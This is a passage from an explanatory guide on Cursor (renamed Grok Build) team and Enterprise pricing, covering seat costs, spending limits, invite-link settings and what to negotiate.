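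The two plans cost the same at $120 of third-party usage, as long as the old seats included at least that much between them, so the break-even point doesn't depend much on the guess about the old allowances. The guess matters more above $120. If the old seats included only $200, for instance, switching would never cost more than $80 extra.

The saving also depends on who uses the third-party models. If one person on a Standard seat does all the work with Claude, only that seat's $20 allowance counts, because the old seats can't share usage either. The company then saves $100 a month by switching, however large its Claude bill.

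The old seats cost the equivalent of $448 a month with annual billing. Moving to the new seats on monthly billing would save $8 a month, and a few Claude tasks would cancel that saving.

### Moving a team

A team owner or administrator can switch the whole team on Cursor's website. The switch is final, as it is for individual plans, and Cornelißen warns that even Cursor's support staff can't reverse it. Existing teams have little reason to hurry, because they can still add seats and change seat types on the old plan.

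The most useful preparation is a month of usage data broken down by model. Cornelißen suggests switching if nearly all the work runs on Grok or Composer, and budgeting at API prices plus the surcharge if much of it runs on Claude or Gemini. He also advises companies to check who they are contracting with and which subcontractors handle their data, and to look separately at Grok Bot and at employees linking their private X accounts.

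It is also unclear whether teams will keep access to GPT. AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026) reports that access to OpenAI's models has continued past the proposed cutoff on 12 November, with no end date announced. But Cornelißen found that OpenAI's models were no longer on Cursor's list on 1 December.

Cursor changed its name to Grok Build on 30 November (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*). From 7 December, people who call the agent from Slack, GitHub, Linear or Jira should write @Build instead of @Cursor, so some teams may need to edit old templates and automated messages whether or not they switch plans. The new name doesn't affect prices.

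According to Cursor, joining a team automatically cancels an employee's individual Cursor subscription, including any legacy plan, and refunds the unused usage. This presumably doesn't apply to Free seats, which rely on a personal plan.

### Keeping the bill under control

Only administrators can buy credit, turn on Auto Top-up or change the limits. They can set a monthly limit on extra usage for the whole team, a default limit for each member, and exceptions for particular people.

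Individual limits matter because the balance is shared. Without them, one person's runaway agent can spend all the credit and leave nine colleagues without Claude for the rest of the month. In June, Cursor offered individual limits only to Enterprise customers, so they are new for self-service teams. On the older seats, on-demand usage is also on by default and billed afterwards, which makes a surprise bill more likely than under the prepaid system.

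Seats can also raise the bill, because anyone with an invite link can join and links can't assign Free seats. Links last a long time, but an administrator can revoke old ones or restrict invitations to the company's email domain. The setting that lets anyone with a matching email address join without an invitation calls for the same caution.

On the new plan, removing someone frees their seat for someone else, but the company keeps paying for the seat until an administrator also reduces the number of seats. The reduction takes effect at the end of the billing period. Changes of seat tier follow the same timing as individual upgrades and downgrades, with a pro-rated charge for an upgrade.

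### When Enterprise is worth negotiating

Cursor recommends Teams for engineering groups of up to 25 people and Enterprise for those with more demanding requirements. Some companies have to choose Enterprise. For example, a US healthcare provider may need a signed agreement on handling patient data, which Cursor offers only on that plan, and a company that can't pay software bills by card needs invoicing.

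For everyone else, the strongest financial reason is pooled usage, though it is worth nothing to a team whose members all use about the same amount. Suppose ten people on Premium seats have 40 Plus allowances a week between them. Two of them need 12 each and the other eight need one each, for a total of 32. On Teams, the two heavy users run out even though the company has paid for enough to cover everyone. Moving them to Super seats solves the problem but raises the monthly bill from $300 to $440. A shared pool of 40 allowances would also solve it, so pooling is worth up to $140 a month to this company.

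If a pool also covers third-party models, a few people working with Claude can use up what the rest of the company needs for Grok. In the forum thread that Epsilon123 started, an Enterprise customer asked why Grok 4.5 wasn't using a separate allowance for Cursor's own models, and Cursor explained that the customer's plan had one committed amount for everything. A buyer should ask whether the new Enterprise pool works the same way and what happens to any unused commitment.

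Larger companies can also ask for a volume discount. SpaceXSI publishes no Enterprise prices, so the cost of the equivalent Teams seats is the natural starting point. Companies can also try to negotiate the surcharge, which costs $100 a month for a company that uses 400 million eligible tokens. The most valuable concession might be a contract that states the pool size in dollars or tokens, because none of the self-service plans does.
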